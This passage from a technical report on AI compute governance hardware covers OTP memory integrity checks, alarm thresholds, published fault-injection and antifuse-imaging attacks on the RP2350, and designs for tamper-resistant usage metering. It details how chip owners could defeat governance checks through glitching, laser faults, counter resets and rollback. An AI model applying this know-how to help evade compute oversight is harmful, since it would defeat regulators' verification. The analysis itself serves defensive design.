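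These percentages are averages over many codes and errors. Once a chip's code is fixed, a pattern of errors in the data either always passes the check or always fails it. An attacker who finds a pattern that passes can use it again on that chip and on every other chip with the same code.

### Check bits that depend on the address

A fault on the address lines can make the chip read an intact word from the wrong address, so it might mistake a calibration value for a usage limit. Ordinary check bits don't reveal this, because the word still matches its check bits.

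Wu and colleagues calculate the check bits from the address and the data together. In their example, a data word has check bits of 6 at one address but would have 2 at the next. If the chip tries to read the second address and the memory returns the word from the first, the chip calculates check bits of 2, which don't match the stored 6, and raises an alarm. Wu and colleagues designed the method for ordinary rewritable memory, but a manufacturer could calculate the same check bits when programming one-time programmable memory.

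With eight check bits, roughly one wrong address in 256 would still pass by chance. A more serious problem arises if the fault changes the address before the checking circuit receives it. The chip then fetches the wrong word and checks it against the same wrong address, so the check passes. The checking circuit therefore needs to receive the address by a separate route.

### Cryptographic digests

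A digest is a short value calculated from a block of settings. The maker stores it beside the block, and the chip recalculates it after reading the block and compares the two. Changing, moving or swapping words in the block gives a different digest. The chance that a random false block matches a given 64-bit digest is about 5 × 10<sup>−20</sup>, so an attacker would do better to disturb the comparison, which produces a single yes-or-no result.

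A digest also doesn't prove who wrote the settings. OpenTitan's controller calculates its digests with constants built into the circuit, and Open Se Cura describes these constants as global, so every chip of one design shares them. Anyone who recovered them from one chip could calculate a correct digest for false settings. They would still have to write the false settings and the new digest into memory, so locking the block against writing is as important as the digest.

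### How OpenTitan combines the checks

OpenTitan's controller divides the OTP memory into partitions, each with its own access rules. At power-up, the controller copies values from the memory into the shadow registers, and the memory checks each read for errors. For the partitions that hold hardware settings and secrets, the controller then calculates a digest of the register contents and releases the values only if this digest matches the stored one.

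Three checks continue while the chip runs:

- An error-correcting code, with eight check bits for each 64-bit block, monitors the shadow registers continuously.
- The integrity check recalculates the digest from the shadow registers at semi-random intervals and compares it with the digest that the controller read at start-up. This catches faults in the registers. It does not look at the memory again.
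- The consistency check rereads the memory at semi-random intervals. For a partition with a digest, the controller rereads only the digest and compares it with its copy.

The integrity check compares the copied settings against the copied digest, and the consistency check compares the copied digest against the stored one, so the controller needs to reread only the digest. A false setting with a matching false digest would pass the integrity check but fail the consistency check. The partition that holds the life-cycle state has no digest because it can still be updated. The controller rereads all of that partition and pauses the background checks on it during an update to avoid a false alarm.

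The hardware runs no background checks on some partitions. Open Se Cura explains that software reads its own configuration values only once or rarely, so it can check them as it uses them. OpenTitan's current reference page, *Registers*, lists a separate partition for the root of trust's code-signing data, which neither of the timed checks covers. This is a significant gap for governance because most other settings depend on the key that determines which firmware a chip accepts. Protecting that key depends on the start-up software checking it correctly when it is used.

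Two chips could use the same open-source controller and still differ greatly in how easily an attacker could cause a misreading, because each chipmaker buys the memory block itself from a supplier. The block's design is not public, but Open Se Cura lists what the controller's designers assume about it. The block must hide its contents from an optical microscope and must not wear out from frequent reading. The specification only recommends built-in fault detectors, error correction and defences against interrupted programming, with examples that include complementary storage and voting. It doesn't mention guard reads.

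### How long a false copy can survive

Suppose random checks happen once a minute on average, and the time since the last check doesn't help predict the next one. A false copy then lasts at least t minutes with probability e<sup>−t</sup>, which is about 0.7 per cent for five minutes.

OpenTitan's intervals have a fixed maximum instead. With the clock at 24 megahertz, OpenTitan recommends a maximum of about 2.8 seconds between integrity checks and about 716 seconds, or 12 minutes, between consistency checks. If the intervals are spread evenly between zero and the maximum and a fault begins at a random moment, the next check comes after a third of the maximum on average, which is 0.9 seconds for an integrity check and about four minutes for a consistency check. A fault that only the consistency check can catch would remain undetected for five minutes with probability (1 − 300/716)<sup>2</sup>,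 or 34 per cent, but could not remain undetected for longer than 12 minutes.

Either delay is short for a usage limit that applies to weeks of training, but long for a setting that matters only for an instant. If a signature check takes ten milliseconds and the key is false only for that time, a background check that runs once a minute on average has a 1 in 6,000 chance of falling within it. For OpenTitan's integrity checks, which average 1.4 seconds apart, the chance would be about 1 in 140. Background checks are therefore useful for settings that the hardware reads all the time, such as a debug lock or a limit on connections to other chips. If the chip needs a key only at start-up, it must read the key repeatedly, and it should repeat the signature check too.

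According to OpenTitan, both timers are off by default, and start-up software has to switch them on. The software can then lock the timer settings so that later software can't change them. The controller also has an optional time limit for completing a check, which is off by default too. A check can take up to roughly 25,000 clock cycles, or about a millisecond, and OpenTitan recommends a limit of at least 100,000 cycles. The limit matters because heavy traffic might delay background checks, which have the lowest priority when several parts of the chip request access to the memory.

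The controller chooses the intervals using a 40-bit pseudo-random generator that it periodically reseeds with fresh randomness. Open Se Cura also instructs chipmakers to replace the published starting seed before manufacture.

### What happens after an alarm

When a check fails, the controller sends a fatal alert, returns its outputs to their defaults and, for serious errors, stops accepting commands. OpenTitan's *Alert Handler Technical Specification* describes a separate circuit, the alert handler, that collects alerts from across the chip and passes them to the processor. If the processor fails to handle an alert, the hardware responds by itself, for example by resetting the chip.

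An attacker might try to block the alarm instead of avoiding the check. Wu and colleagues point out that a single wire reporting "error" or "no error" is easy to defeat, because the attacker can hold it at "no error". In their design, the error signal follows a changing pseudo-random sequence while there is no error, and any departure from the sequence counts as an alarm. OpenTitan uses pairs of wires that carry opposite signals, and its alert handler regularly tests whether each sender still responds.

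Software can also stop the alert handler from responding. OpenTitan's *Programmer’s Guide* describes a command that clears the count of alerts and cancels a response already under way. A chipmaker can prevent this by having the start-up software disable the command. According to OpenTitan's *Software APIs*, only a reset of the whole chip clears the alert handler's final state.

A system reset restores the memory controller after a fatal error, according to Open Se Cura's copy of the specification, which states no limit on the number of resets. Restoring the controller makes sense for ordinary security, since the owner wants the chip to work again after a stray fault. But an owner trying to defeat the check can restart the chip and try again. A limit on retries is the most obvious addition this design would need for a governed chip.

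The public evidence that the alarms work comes largely from simulation. OpenTitan's *otp ctrl testplan* includes tests that inject errors into a simulated memory, set the time limit too short for a check to finish, or write to a partition after its digest has been calculated. The engineers then confirm that the right alerts appear. These simulations test the controller's logic but not how a manufactured chip behaves when someone disturbs its power supply.

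### How many alarms to allow

In the three-read example, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.001, leaves all three readings correct with probability 0.729, and makes the readings disagree, which raises an alarm, with probability 0.27. The attacker therefore causes about 270 alarms per success. If the first alarm permanently disabled a chip, the attacker would lose about 270 chips per success, or $8.1 million at $30,000 a chip. Nobody could unlock 10,000 chips this way, but someone who needed one chip's signing key might pay that much. With the additional 0.01 probability of a shared failure, the loss falls to about 24 chips, or $730,000, because a disturbance that corrupts every read raises no alarm.

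Disabling a chip at the first alarm would also penalize honest owners whose chips raise false alarms. Suppose a chip raises a false alarm once every ten years on average and stays in service for five. The table compares different limits, using the same invented probabilities for the attack.

| Alarm at which the chip locks permanently | Attacker succeeds first, if reads fail independently | Attacker succeeds first, with a 0.01 chance of shared failure | Honest chips locked in five years, out of 10,000 |
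|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.4% | 4% | 3,935 |
| 3rd | 1.1% | 11% | 144 |
| 5th | 1.8% | 18% | 2 |
| 10th | 3.6% | 33% | Fewer than 1 |

A limit of five would hardly affect honest owners and would still keep an attacker's chance of success to about 2 per cent per chip, as long as the reads fail independently. If the reads can fail together, the attacker's chance is about ten times higher at any limit. Designers would therefore gain more from separating the reads than from tightening the limit.

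The chip has to keep its alarm count when it loses power, or the owner could clear the count by restarting. It could burn one OTP bit per alarm, so a limit of five would take five bits. But an attacker who noticed the alarm might cut the power before the chip had finished writing. Open Se Cura warns that a reset during programming can corrupt the stored value. A safer method is to record an attempt before the sensitive read and cancel the record once the read has passed every check. Burned OTP bits can't be cleared, so this method needs a protected counter like the one usage metering requires.

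A saboteur could also use permanent locking to disable chips. A milder penalty would lock the chip only until the manufacturer or regulator had examined it. This would slow an attacker almost as much, but someone would have to decide whether each alarm was genuine.

### Tampering that the checks leave open

Checks on reads protect a value's accuracy but not its secrecy. Imaging the antifuses directly, as Zonenberg and colleagues did, involves no read and so sets off no check. OpenTitan's controller scrambles the secret partitions, which makes such an image harder to use. However, Open Se Cura acknowledges that the scrambling key must be part of the circuit design and shared by all chips, because there is nowhere else to store a unique one. Frequent rereading could even help an attacker who tries to learn a secret by measuring the chip's power use, since each read allows another measurement.

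The checks also don't cover the wiring after the shadow register. An attacker with a focused ion beam could cut the wire that carries the debug lock from its register to the test port and tie the port's end to "unlocked". The memory, the register and the digest would remain correct, so every check would keep passing. A second comparison at the test port would move this weak point closer to the logic but not remove it, because the attacker could edit the circuit after that comparison.

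The checks can confirm that the chip has read its licence-checking key correctly, but they cannot confirm that a usage count is accurate, because the meter may have missed some cycles.

### Applying the checks to an AI chip

O'Gara and colleagues discuss protecting governance settings only in general terms. They want persistent memory that only one trusted component can read or write, and suggest placing flash memory inside a secure enclosure with a filtered power supply. They add that the chip could detect and respond to fault injection. They don't specify how many times the chip should read a setting, when it should check it again, or how many alarms it should tolerate.

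OpenTitan's design answers some of these questions. A chipmaker could put permitted cluster sizes, debug locks and similar values in a hardware partition, where both timed checks would cover them. The fingerprint of the firmware-signing key would need further protection at start-up, ideally two copies in separate memory blocks, with complements and address-dependent check bits. The start-up software would have to switch on the timers and lock them before any of the owner's code ran. The background checks begin only after the first software is running, so only the start-up checks can protect the reads used to check whether that software is genuine.

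The added circuit area should be small, since the settings amount to a few hundred or a few thousand bits. False alarms may be a bigger problem. At OpenTitan's recommended maximum, a chip makes about 88,000 consistency checks a year, so a cluster of 10,000 chips makes roughly 880 million. If one check in a billion failed by accident, the cluster would have about one false alarm a year, which is tolerable, but at one in a million it would have more than two a day.

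Nobody can tell from the specification which figure is closer for an AI accelerator. O'Gara and colleagues note that existing protections have had little testing on high-performance chips, which draw hundreds of watts and run at gigahertz speeds. They would like to see such tests, but these may be difficult without the chip designers' cooperation, so they suggest starting with field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic a researcher can reconfigure. Tests on an FPGA would show whether the controller's logic withstands real disturbances, but an FPGA would not have the same OTP cells, sensing circuits or power supply as the accelerator.

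## What public attack tests found

There appear to be no published attack tests of the OTP memory in an AI accelerator. The closest substitute is a 2024 hacking contest on the RP2350, a Raspberry Pi microcontroller that sells for about a dollar. At start-up, it reads its security settings from antifuse memory and checks them with guard reads. It also has a coprocessor that adds random delays to the start-up code, and glitch detectors, which are circuits that raise an alarm when they sense a disturbance. CCC's *Of Boot Vectors and Double Glitches*, a conference talk about the contest, presents the RP2350 as one of the first generally available microcontrollers with active protection against fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip to cause a useful error.

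Raspberry Pi conceded at the launch that anything can be hacked with enough time and resources. It offered $10,000 to the first person to retrieve a 128-bit secret from the chip's OTP memory. A lock on the memory protected the secret, as did secure boot, which restricts the chip to firmware signed with a particular key. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) mentions a test board that gave entrants easier access to the chip's power and clock lines. Nobody claimed the prize in the first month, so Raspberry Pi doubled it to $20,000 and extended the deadline to the end of 2024.

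Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* announced four valid entries, all of which required physical access to the chip. The company paid the full prize for each. Hextree, a security team the company had commissioned to evaluate the start-up process and the glitch detectors, found a fifth attack. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes all five.

Contestants had to steal a secret, whereas governance depends more on settings that the chip's owner can't change. Four of the five attacks are still directly relevant to governance, because they either made the chip misread a setting or bypassed a check.

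### Guard reads

Aedan Cullen, an independent researcher, got past the guard reads by making the memory return a stale value. Raspberry Pi had used one fixed guard word, and after a power failure the chip could read that word in place of its settings. The word was also a permissive setting, so the chip started with its debug port open and ran a type of processor core that the stored settings had disabled. This made the secret easy to read.

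The check and the setting failed together because both came from the same output. A designer could avoid this by clearing the output between reads, or by changing the guard word unpredictably so that a stale value would be wrong.

Storing extra copies of each critical flag didn't stop Cullen's attack either. Plin (2026) explains in *Shoot on (Core)Sight*, a study of a later version of the chip, that the memory holds eight copies of each flag and the hardware treats the flag as set if at least three copies are set. To miss a set flag, the chip must misread at least six copies. If each misreading had an independent probability of 0.1, this would happen about once in 43,000 attempts. In Cullen's attack the errors weren't independent, because every copy came through the same faulty output.

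Hextree's attack gave write access to OTP memory that should have been locked, so an attacker could have programmed bits that were still 0. For a governance setting, that might be enough to add or revoke a key. No contestant turned a programmed 1 back into a 0, so the memory did meet a narrow reading of the claim in a Raspberry Pi brochure, which calls it "tamper-proof" because nobody can modify the data once it is programmed.

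### Glitch detectors

The RP2350 has four glitch detectors, which reset the chip when they sense a disturbance. Hextree found that the detectors, at their highest sensitivity, caught many voltage disturbances but missed enough to make attacks feasible with some effort. Raspberry Pi's account gives no detection rate. Because detection only resets the chip, the attacker can try again.

According to Muench and colleagues, some of the misses happened because the detectors were calibrated for the chip's normal clock speed, but part of the start-up code ran on a slower clock. An accelerator that changes speed to save power would need detectors that work at every speed it uses, including its start-up speed.

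A second problem was that each detector senses conditions at one place on the chip, while an electromagnetic or laser pulse can affect a small area somewhere else. IOActive, a security firm, questioned whether four detectors could cover the chip against such faults. It also pointed out that users can monitor the detectors' output without triggering a reset, which helps an attacker learn what the detectors miss. A governed chip should hide that output from its owner.

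Spreading more detectors across a chip might help. *Design-Agnostic Distributed Timing Fault Injection Monitor With End-to-End Design Automation* (2025) reports tests of a monitor built this way. With the chip running at 100 megahertz, the monitor detected supply disturbances as small as 120 millivolts lasting 9 nanoseconds. It also detected rapid heating and cooling, and raised no alarm when the temperature drifted by two degrees a minute. The researchers lacked the equipment to test electromagnetic pulses, but expected their effects to be similar to or weaker than those of voltage disturbances. The RP2350 results give reason to doubt this, because pulses got past detectors on that chip that caught many voltage disturbances. A distributed monitor might do better, but it would have to be tested with pulses to confirm that.

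### Random delays and hardened code

Hextree found that side-channel measurements, such as readings of a chip's power use or emissions, could reveal the random delays that the RP2350's coprocessor inserts, which makes the delays much less useful as a defense. In the earlier example, where a read can fall at any of 1,000 moments, an attacker who could see the delay and react in time would succeed once in ten attempts instead of once in 10,000.

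The start-up code had its own protections, and three attacks got around them. Marius Muench, of the University of Birmingham, made the chip restart into unsigned code. The code that received the restart request had been hardened against faults, but it passed control to shared code that did not check the request again. Skipping one instruction was enough to select a restart mode reserved for trusted firmware. The weakness came partly from how the compiler had arranged the instructions, so a review of the source code alone could have missed it. The attack took Muench several months and many failed approaches.

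Kévin Courdesses used a laser to interfere with a chip's signature check. The fault made the chip check different data that had a valid signature, and then run unsigned firmware. A governed chip would have the same problem if it loaded firmware or a licence into one area of memory and verified another.

Hextree used two faults to stop the chip from locking a page of OTP memory. The code calculated each lock value twice and compared the results, but Hextree could disturb both calculations with reasonable reliability. Designers often add a second calculation because they assume that two precise faults are much harder to cause than one.

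### Reading the antifuses directly

Zonenberg and colleagues imaged the memory cells with a focused ion beam, so they didn't need to cause a fault. Previously known methods worked on a few cells at a time, and cutting out and photographing the cells of a 256-bit key would have cost more than half a million dollars. The new method takes a day of chip preparation and a few hours of imaging. The machine costs several hundred thousand dollars, but one university rents its machine out for $200 an hour, plus $165 an hour for staff assistance. At those rates, five hours would cost about $1,800.

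As published, the method can't distinguish between two neighbouring cells that share an electrical contact, and shows only whether at least one of them is programmed. Raspberry Pi therefore describes the extraction as almost demonstrated. But if a key sits beside blank memory, the image reveals the whole key. Zonenberg and colleagues think this layout will be common in real products.

Raspberry Pi recommends programming exactly one cell in each pair, so that every pair looks the same. In case someone eventually finds a way to tell the two cells apart, it also suggests storing a larger block of such pairs and calculating the secret from the whole block with a hash function. The hash gives an unrelated result if even one bit is wrong.

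Suppose an attacker learns to read each pair correctly 99 per cent of the time. If a 256-bit key were stored directly, the attacker's copy would contain two or three errors on average, and a computer could find them by trying a few million combinations. A copy of a 2,048-pair block would contain about 20 errors, and there are more than 10<sup>47</sup> ways to choose 20 bits out of 2,048. The same error rate is therefore a serious obstacle with the larger block, although an attacker who could read every pair reliably would still get the secret.

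The method destroys the chip, so anyone who used it to steal an AI accelerator's report-signing key would lose that accelerator. Zonenberg and colleagues advise designers to give each device its own key and not to assume that any semiconductor memory is unreadable.

### What Raspberry Pi changed

After the contest, Raspberry Pi lowered its estimates of how well its glitch detectors worked, how hard it was to cause several faults when the timing was uncertain, and how much a laser attack cost. Courdesses had built his own laser equipment on a limited budget.

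In July 2025 Raspberry Pi released a revised chip, the A4. The company's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* lists fixes for every attack from the contest except the imaging of antifuses.

| Weakness | Remedy for chips already sold | Revised chip |
|---|---|---|
| Guard word accepted as a setting | None | Fixed in the circuits around the memory |
| Restart into unsigned code | Permanently disable that restart mode | Fixed in start-up code |
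| Signature check on the wrong data | None | Fixed in start-up code |
| Memory page left unlocked | Disable the USB bootloader, which also ends firmware updates over USB | Fixed in start-up code |
| Antifuses readable with an ion beam | Store secrets in paired cells | Not fixed |

All these fixes required new chips, because the code that runs first at start-up is built into the chip's circuitry. Raspberry Pi stopped making the original version and withdrew unsold stock, but it had already sold more than half a million of its own RP2350 boards. If an AI chipmaker found a similar flaw, every accelerator already installed would still have it. A regulator would have to replace those accelerators or trust their reports less than those from newer ones.

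### A break in the revised chip

Antoine Plin of the security company Ledger broke the debug lock on a revised RP2350 with its glitch detectors at maximum sensitivity. The lock is set in OTP memory, but an ordinary register can override that setting while the chip runs. Plin used laser pulses to change two bits in the register, which left the OTP setting intact. *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026), by the company's research team, Ledger Donjon, notes that the manufacturer's datasheet documents the override.

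More checks on the memory would not have prevented this. Unlike a shadow register, an override register can legitimately differ from the memory, so a mismatch does not prove tampering. Plin concludes that redundancy should extend from the stored setting to the register that grants access. The manufacturer of a governed chip could also remove overrides, but this would make faulty chips harder to diagnose.

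The chip had separate lock bits to stop software from changing the override, but the laser changed it anyway. The pulses also set those lock bits, so software could no longer close the debug port. Even with the port open, Plin could not read the secret after a normal start, because the firmware had locked that page of memory. Plin got past this by using a recovery mode that halted the chip before the firmware could apply the lock. If an AI accelerator relies on firmware to apply usage limits, its designers should check what the chip can do in every mode where that firmware doesn't run.

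Plin says firmware can't fully prevent the attack. The equipment cost about $250,000, and the chip needed destructive preparation to expose its back. Plin tested only one device and calibrated the laser on it before locking it. An attacker who receives a chip already locked would have to calibrate on another sample, and the experiment doesn't show how well that calibration would carry over. The attack also doesn't test the July 2025 fixes, because it targeted a different part of the chip.

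Microchip's secure memory chips have a longer record of being fixed and broken again. A laser attack in 2020 extracted a secret from one model. *Defeating a Secure Element with Multiple Laser Fault Injections* (Hériveaux, 2021) describes extracting the same secret from its successor, using two faults instead of one. Microchip then added further countermeasures, and *Triple Exploit Chain with Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Element* (Hériveaux, 2022) reports three more vulnerabilities. All the versions used the same silicon with different built-in code, and Hériveaux identified the chips' rewritable memory as the weak point. Raspberry Pi likewise kept the original antifuse memory in the revised RP2350, although it changed the circuits around it.

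### What a prize can prove

One valid entry proves that a design can fail under the contest's conditions, but it doesn't establish the failure rate across many chips or the cost of repeating the attack. A contest without a winner is much harder to interpret. The RP2350 contest had no winner after its first month, which might have suggested that the chip was secure, but it had four winning entries three months later.

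Suppose experts put the chance that a chip has an exploitable flaw at 90 per cent, and a contest would find such a flaw, if one exists, 50 per cent of the time. If nobody wins, the chance of a flaw falls only to 82 per cent. Even if the contest would find a flaw 90 per cent of the time, the chance would still be 47 per cent. To use a contest that nobody won as evidence of safety, one needs to know how hard people tried, but contests seldom record failed attempts.

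Raspberry Pi's second contest offers $20,000 for extracting the key from the RP2350 chip's encryption software by measuring physical signals such as power use. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 hacking challenge 2* reported no winner after about three months, and the company's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* reported none after almost six. The company then made the task easier by switching off the software's randomisation, and extended the deadline to 31 October 2026. The lack of a winner may mean the software is strong. But one reader commented that the prize was too small to attract people with the necessary skills, and nothing published about the contest rules that out.

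People who enter these contests also differ from the attackers that matter for AI governance. Raspberry Pi paid a total of $80,000 for the four winning entries, while the secret project in Petrie's threat model has a budget of $1 billion. A state that found a weakness would also have good reason to keep it secret.

Researchers also tend to test chips that are easy to get. Zonenberg and colleagues looked for one that was cheap, available without a confidentiality agreement and programmable by its users, which excluded many smartcard chips. AI accelerators are expensive and may not meet the other criteria either. The lack of published attacks on their OTP memory is therefore weak evidence that the memory is secure.

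### How far the results apply to AI accelerators

The cost figures are a poor guide to the cost of attacking AI accelerators, partly because accelerators have much finer circuits than the RP2350. An infrared laser spot is roughly a micrometre across at best, so it would cover more transistors on a finer chip. That would make it harder to change one chosen bit, although a single pulse might corrupt several copies of a setting stored side by side. Zonenberg and colleagues expect their imaging method to work on antifuses from many factories and processes, but Raspberry Pi points out that they haven't tried it on any others.

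Packaging would also slow an attacker down. An accelerator shares its package with stacks of memory, and an attacker who wants a working chip afterwards must expose the silicon without breaking its connections to that memory. An accelerator could also generate the power supply for its OTP memory internally, whereas the RP2350 takes it from an external pin. However, an accelerator's power draw rises and falls sharply with its workload, so a sensitive glitch detector would probably raise more false alarms than on a microcontroller.

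Practising an attack is also much more expensive on AI accelerators. Ruining 100 RP2350s costs about $100, while ruining 100 accelerators at $30,000 each costs $3 million. That cost would stop most academics and hobbyists, but it is 0.3 per cent of a $1 billion budget.

The design errors carry over better to AI chips because they don't depend on the size of the circuits. A large chip can also have a guard word that can be mistaken for a setting, or an unprotected register that overrides a permanent lock. AI accelerators are likely to store their basic settings in similar memory and read them at start-up. Their owners could also work on them undisturbed for months, as the contestants did.

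Evidence from larger processors supports this. AMD's EPYC Milan, a modern server processor, left its secret fuse region open to writes. *SoK* (2025), a survey of fault injection, lists voltage disturbance as the cheapest method against certain Intel and AMD processors, at $30. That figure covers causing a fault, but finding one that defeats a particular protection can take months, as it did for Muench.

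Microsoft's Xbox 360 console shows how cheap an attack can become once someone has done that work. Hackers found in 2011 that disturbing its processor at start-up could defeat its cryptographic checks. The method needed a small add-on board in each console and precise timing that varied between hardware revisions. Tom's Hardware's *Modder finishes nine-year Xbox 360 voltage glitch mod with a $4 microcontroller* (2026) describes a hobbyist who gave up on the modification in 2017 and completed it in 2026. He used the add-on board he already owned, timing files someone else had prepared, and a $4 microcontroller board in place of specialised programming equipment.

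An add-on board of this kind can repeat the disturbance at every start, so the owner of thousands of machines wouldn't need a technician at each one. Plin's attack requires someone to open each chip and work on it with a laser. If an AI chipmaker stopped cheap electrical disturbances and left only laser attacks, unlocking 10,000 chips would be much harder, even if a laboratory could break any one of them.

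## Designs for counting and reporting use on the chip

A usage report depends on a running count as well as intact settings. The count rises too fast for OTP memory to hold, so the chip has to keep it in rewritable storage. Published designs adapt the performance counters that GPUs already have, add a guarantee processor beside the accelerator, or spread thousands of small licence-checking circuits, called security blocks, across the chip.

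### What the report has to cover

The count has to include every kind of work the chip can do. If a meter records only floating-point arithmetic, the owner may be able to move some of the work to the integer units, which also multiply matrices. O'Gara and colleagues adapt a list of possible meters from the research organisation RAND. The list includes uses of each arithmetic unit, transfers to memory, transfers between accelerators, energy and clock cycles. Using several meters makes it harder to hide work, and a large disagreement between them suggests that one has failed or been tampered with.

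Usage reports also have to cover every chip in a training run. A developer could leave some out, so O'Gara and colleagues want the verifier to know how the cluster was connected.

The chip then adds the verifier's nonce and signs the result with its private key. Even if that key stays secret, an owner whose software can pass any number to the signing circuit can get a false count signed. The signing circuit should therefore accept counts only from the meter, over a path that the owner's software can't reach.

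### Counters that survive a restart

O'Gara and colleagues propose monotonic counters, which can only go up and which keep their value without power. Fast on-chip memory loses its contents at power-off, while flash memory keeps them but is slow to write and wears out. If a flash cell lasts for 100,000 writes, saving the count every second would wear it out in 28 hours, but saving it every hour would take only 43,800 writes in five years.

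If the chip saves its count only once an hour, an owner can erase 59 minutes of use by cutting the power just before the save, and can repeat this every hour. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding a capacitor that holds enough charge for the chip to save the exact count as the power fails, or having the chip round its count up at every start so that a power cut never lowers the total. Rounding up is safer against an owner who might disable the capacitor, but it counts work that honest owners didn't do. A chip could use both, rounding up only when it finds no complete save.

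Neither remedy stops a rollback, in which the owner restores an old copy of the flash memory. Burned fuses would stop it, but they suit only counts that rise slowly. Besides counting licences, they could record a coarse total of clock cycles. At 1.7 gigahertz, burning one fuse every 10<sup>15</sup> cycles would use about one fuse a week, or about 270 in five years. If flash stored the cycles counted since the last fuse was burned, restoring an old copy could hide at most a week of use.

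A chip can protect larger records with a small amount of secure memory. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to have enough ordinary storage for months of logs, plus secure memory that reveals changes to it. For example, the processor could keep the log in flash and a digest of the latest version in the secure memory. An old copy of the log would then not match the digest.

A counter can also return to zero by overflowing. At the H100's peak of about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> eight-bit operations a second, a 64-bit counter of individual operations would overflow after 2.6 hours. Petrie and Aarne allow 96 bits for each count, which at the same rate would take more than a million years to overflow.

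### When a report doesn't arrive

A chip that has lost power, broken down or been smuggled sends no report, and the verifier can't tell which of these happened. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes "compute accounting" for this problem. The owner shows that all reported work, plus the time chips were idle or offline, adds up to the data centre's full capacity. Any capacity left unexplained counts as possible hidden work.

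The significance of a gap in reporting depends on how many chips stop reporting and for how long. Suppose each chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and the rules limit a training run to 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If 100 chips stop reporting for 90 days, they could perform at most 7.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in that time, less than a tenth of the limit. Reaching the limit in 90 days would take about 1,290 chips. But the same 100 chips could reach it in a little over three years, so the verifier has to add up unexplained gaps instead of judging each one separately.

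Petrie and Aarne suggest that a chip could also send an "all OK" signal at fixed intervals, so that inspectors can investigate any chip that misses one. Under a stronger rule, a chip would not receive its next operating licence until auditors had received satisfactory reports. A chip that stopped reporting would then stop working once its current licence expired, even if inspectors could not reach it.

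Such a rule needs a reliable measure of time. If a licence lasts for a number of clock cycles, an owner can leave the chip off and save the licence for later. Petrie and Aarne suggest that usage reports could reveal this hoarding. A real-time clock could make licences expire on a date, but O'Gara and colleagues note that an owner might slow the clock by changing its temperature or disturbing its power supply. The clock would also need a battery to keep time while the chip is off.

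### Existing performance counters

Engineers use performance counters to find out why a program runs slowly. According to Ansari, who draws on RAND's work, the H100 already tracks floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power consumption, and traffic over NVLink and PCIe. NVLink is Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, and PCIe connects a GPU to the rest of the server.

A GPU's built-in counters are good enough for an owner who wants an accurate measure of its use. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a way to estimate how much of a GPU's arithmetic capacity is in use without changing the customer's software. The method combines the clock frequency with a counter of activity in the tensor units, which do most of the matrix arithmetic. If those units are busy 40 per cent of the time and the clock runs at 90 per cent of its top speed, the GPU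 is using roughly 36 per cent of its capacity.

A verifier would need to know the number format to turn that percentage into a number of operations. GPUs typically perform twice as many eight-bit as sixteen-bit operations per second, so the same 36 per cent could represent two totals, one double the other. The report would have to include the format, which the owner would have a reason to misstate.

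The larger problem is that users can control and reset the counters directly, as O'Gara and colleagues note. This is useful for timing a program, but it means a usage report based on the counters can't be trusted. Ansari considers adapted counters the weakest of the three designs against a hostile owner, because they are accessible through firmware interfaces and were designed for debugging. The count can become false when someone resets the counter, when firmware reads it, or when the driver passes it on, and signing it afterwards would not correct it.

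O'Gara and colleagues therefore distinguish performance counters from "secure meters", which would measure similar things but could not be reset by the owner. A secure meter would return to zero only on an authorised event, such as a licence renewal. Researchers still need to work out how to prevent other resets and how to carry the count safely to the part of the chip that signs it.

New firmware could provide an early version without new hardware, but the chipmaker would have to sign it. According to Petrie and Aarne, each Nvidia GPU reportedly contains 10 to 40 small control processors, one of which can access everything on the GPU, including the memory controllers. Firmware on that processor could read the counters, add up their values and sign a report. An attacker who stole a signing key or exploited a single flaw in the firmware could falsify the counts of a whole generation of chips.

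Some researchers doubt the GPU's own numbers and have looked for measurements that don't depend on them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) tests timing and memory behaviour as signs of use, and *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines electrical power as a check on hidden work.

### What a guarantee processor can observe

The guarantee processor in the flexHEG proposals would share a secure enclosure with the accelerator. It would be much simpler than the accelerator, so its makers could publish the whole design, which chipmakers are unlikely to do for a GPU.

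Petrie and Aarne list five things a monitoring processor might observe: the contents of the accelerator's memory, the instructions sent to it, its network traffic, its performance counters and its power use. If the processor compared all five, an attacker would have to falsify them consistently to deceive it.

The reliability of these observations depends on where the processor sits. A plug-in card could request data from the accelerator's memory over PCIe, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might forge the responses. Nvidia's current confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from the machine's operator, also blocks such reads by other companies' devices. Petrie and Aarne prefer an "interlock", a guarantee processor on the only path by which data and instructions enter the accelerator. It could monitor everything that passes and block it if necessary, without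 relying on the accelerator's internal workings.

The cost of an interlock depends on how much data flows along that path. Petrie and Aarne estimate what it would take to encrypt the traffic, assuming 75 operations per byte and comparing the total with the H100's peak arithmetic rate:

| Traffic to encrypt | Volume per second | Share of the H100's peak rate |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe, to the server and wider network | 128 gigabytes | 0.5% |
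| NVLink, between accelerators | 900 gigabytes | 3% |
| Accelerator to its own memory | 3,000 gigabytes | 11% |

The PCIe calculation mistakenly repeats the 3,000-gigabyte figure, but its result of 0.5 per cent is correct for 128 gigabytes. All three shares are order-of-magnitude estimates that leave out delay, and dedicated encryption circuits might do better. Ansari notes that nobody has published how much performance a chip loses when all its traffic passes through a guarantee processor.

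Petrie and Aarne recommend placing a first version of the guarantee processor at the network interface controller (NIC), which connects accelerators to the wider data-centre network. Data centres can already replace NICs with another company's model, and many NICs contain processors and encryption circuits. But a NIC doesn't carry the data that neighbouring accelerators exchange over NVLink. A guarantee processor there would have to treat each NVLink-connected group as one large accelerator, or rely on memory reads that an attacker might forge.

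### Checking the work on one accelerator

The guarantee processor needs a correct count of the operations on the accelerator beside it before it can add up the total for a cluster. Petrie and Aarne assume that it has this count, from performance counters, the accelerator's instructions or power use. This is a large assumption, because if the count comes from a performance counter that the owner can reset, the guarantee processor will report a false total.

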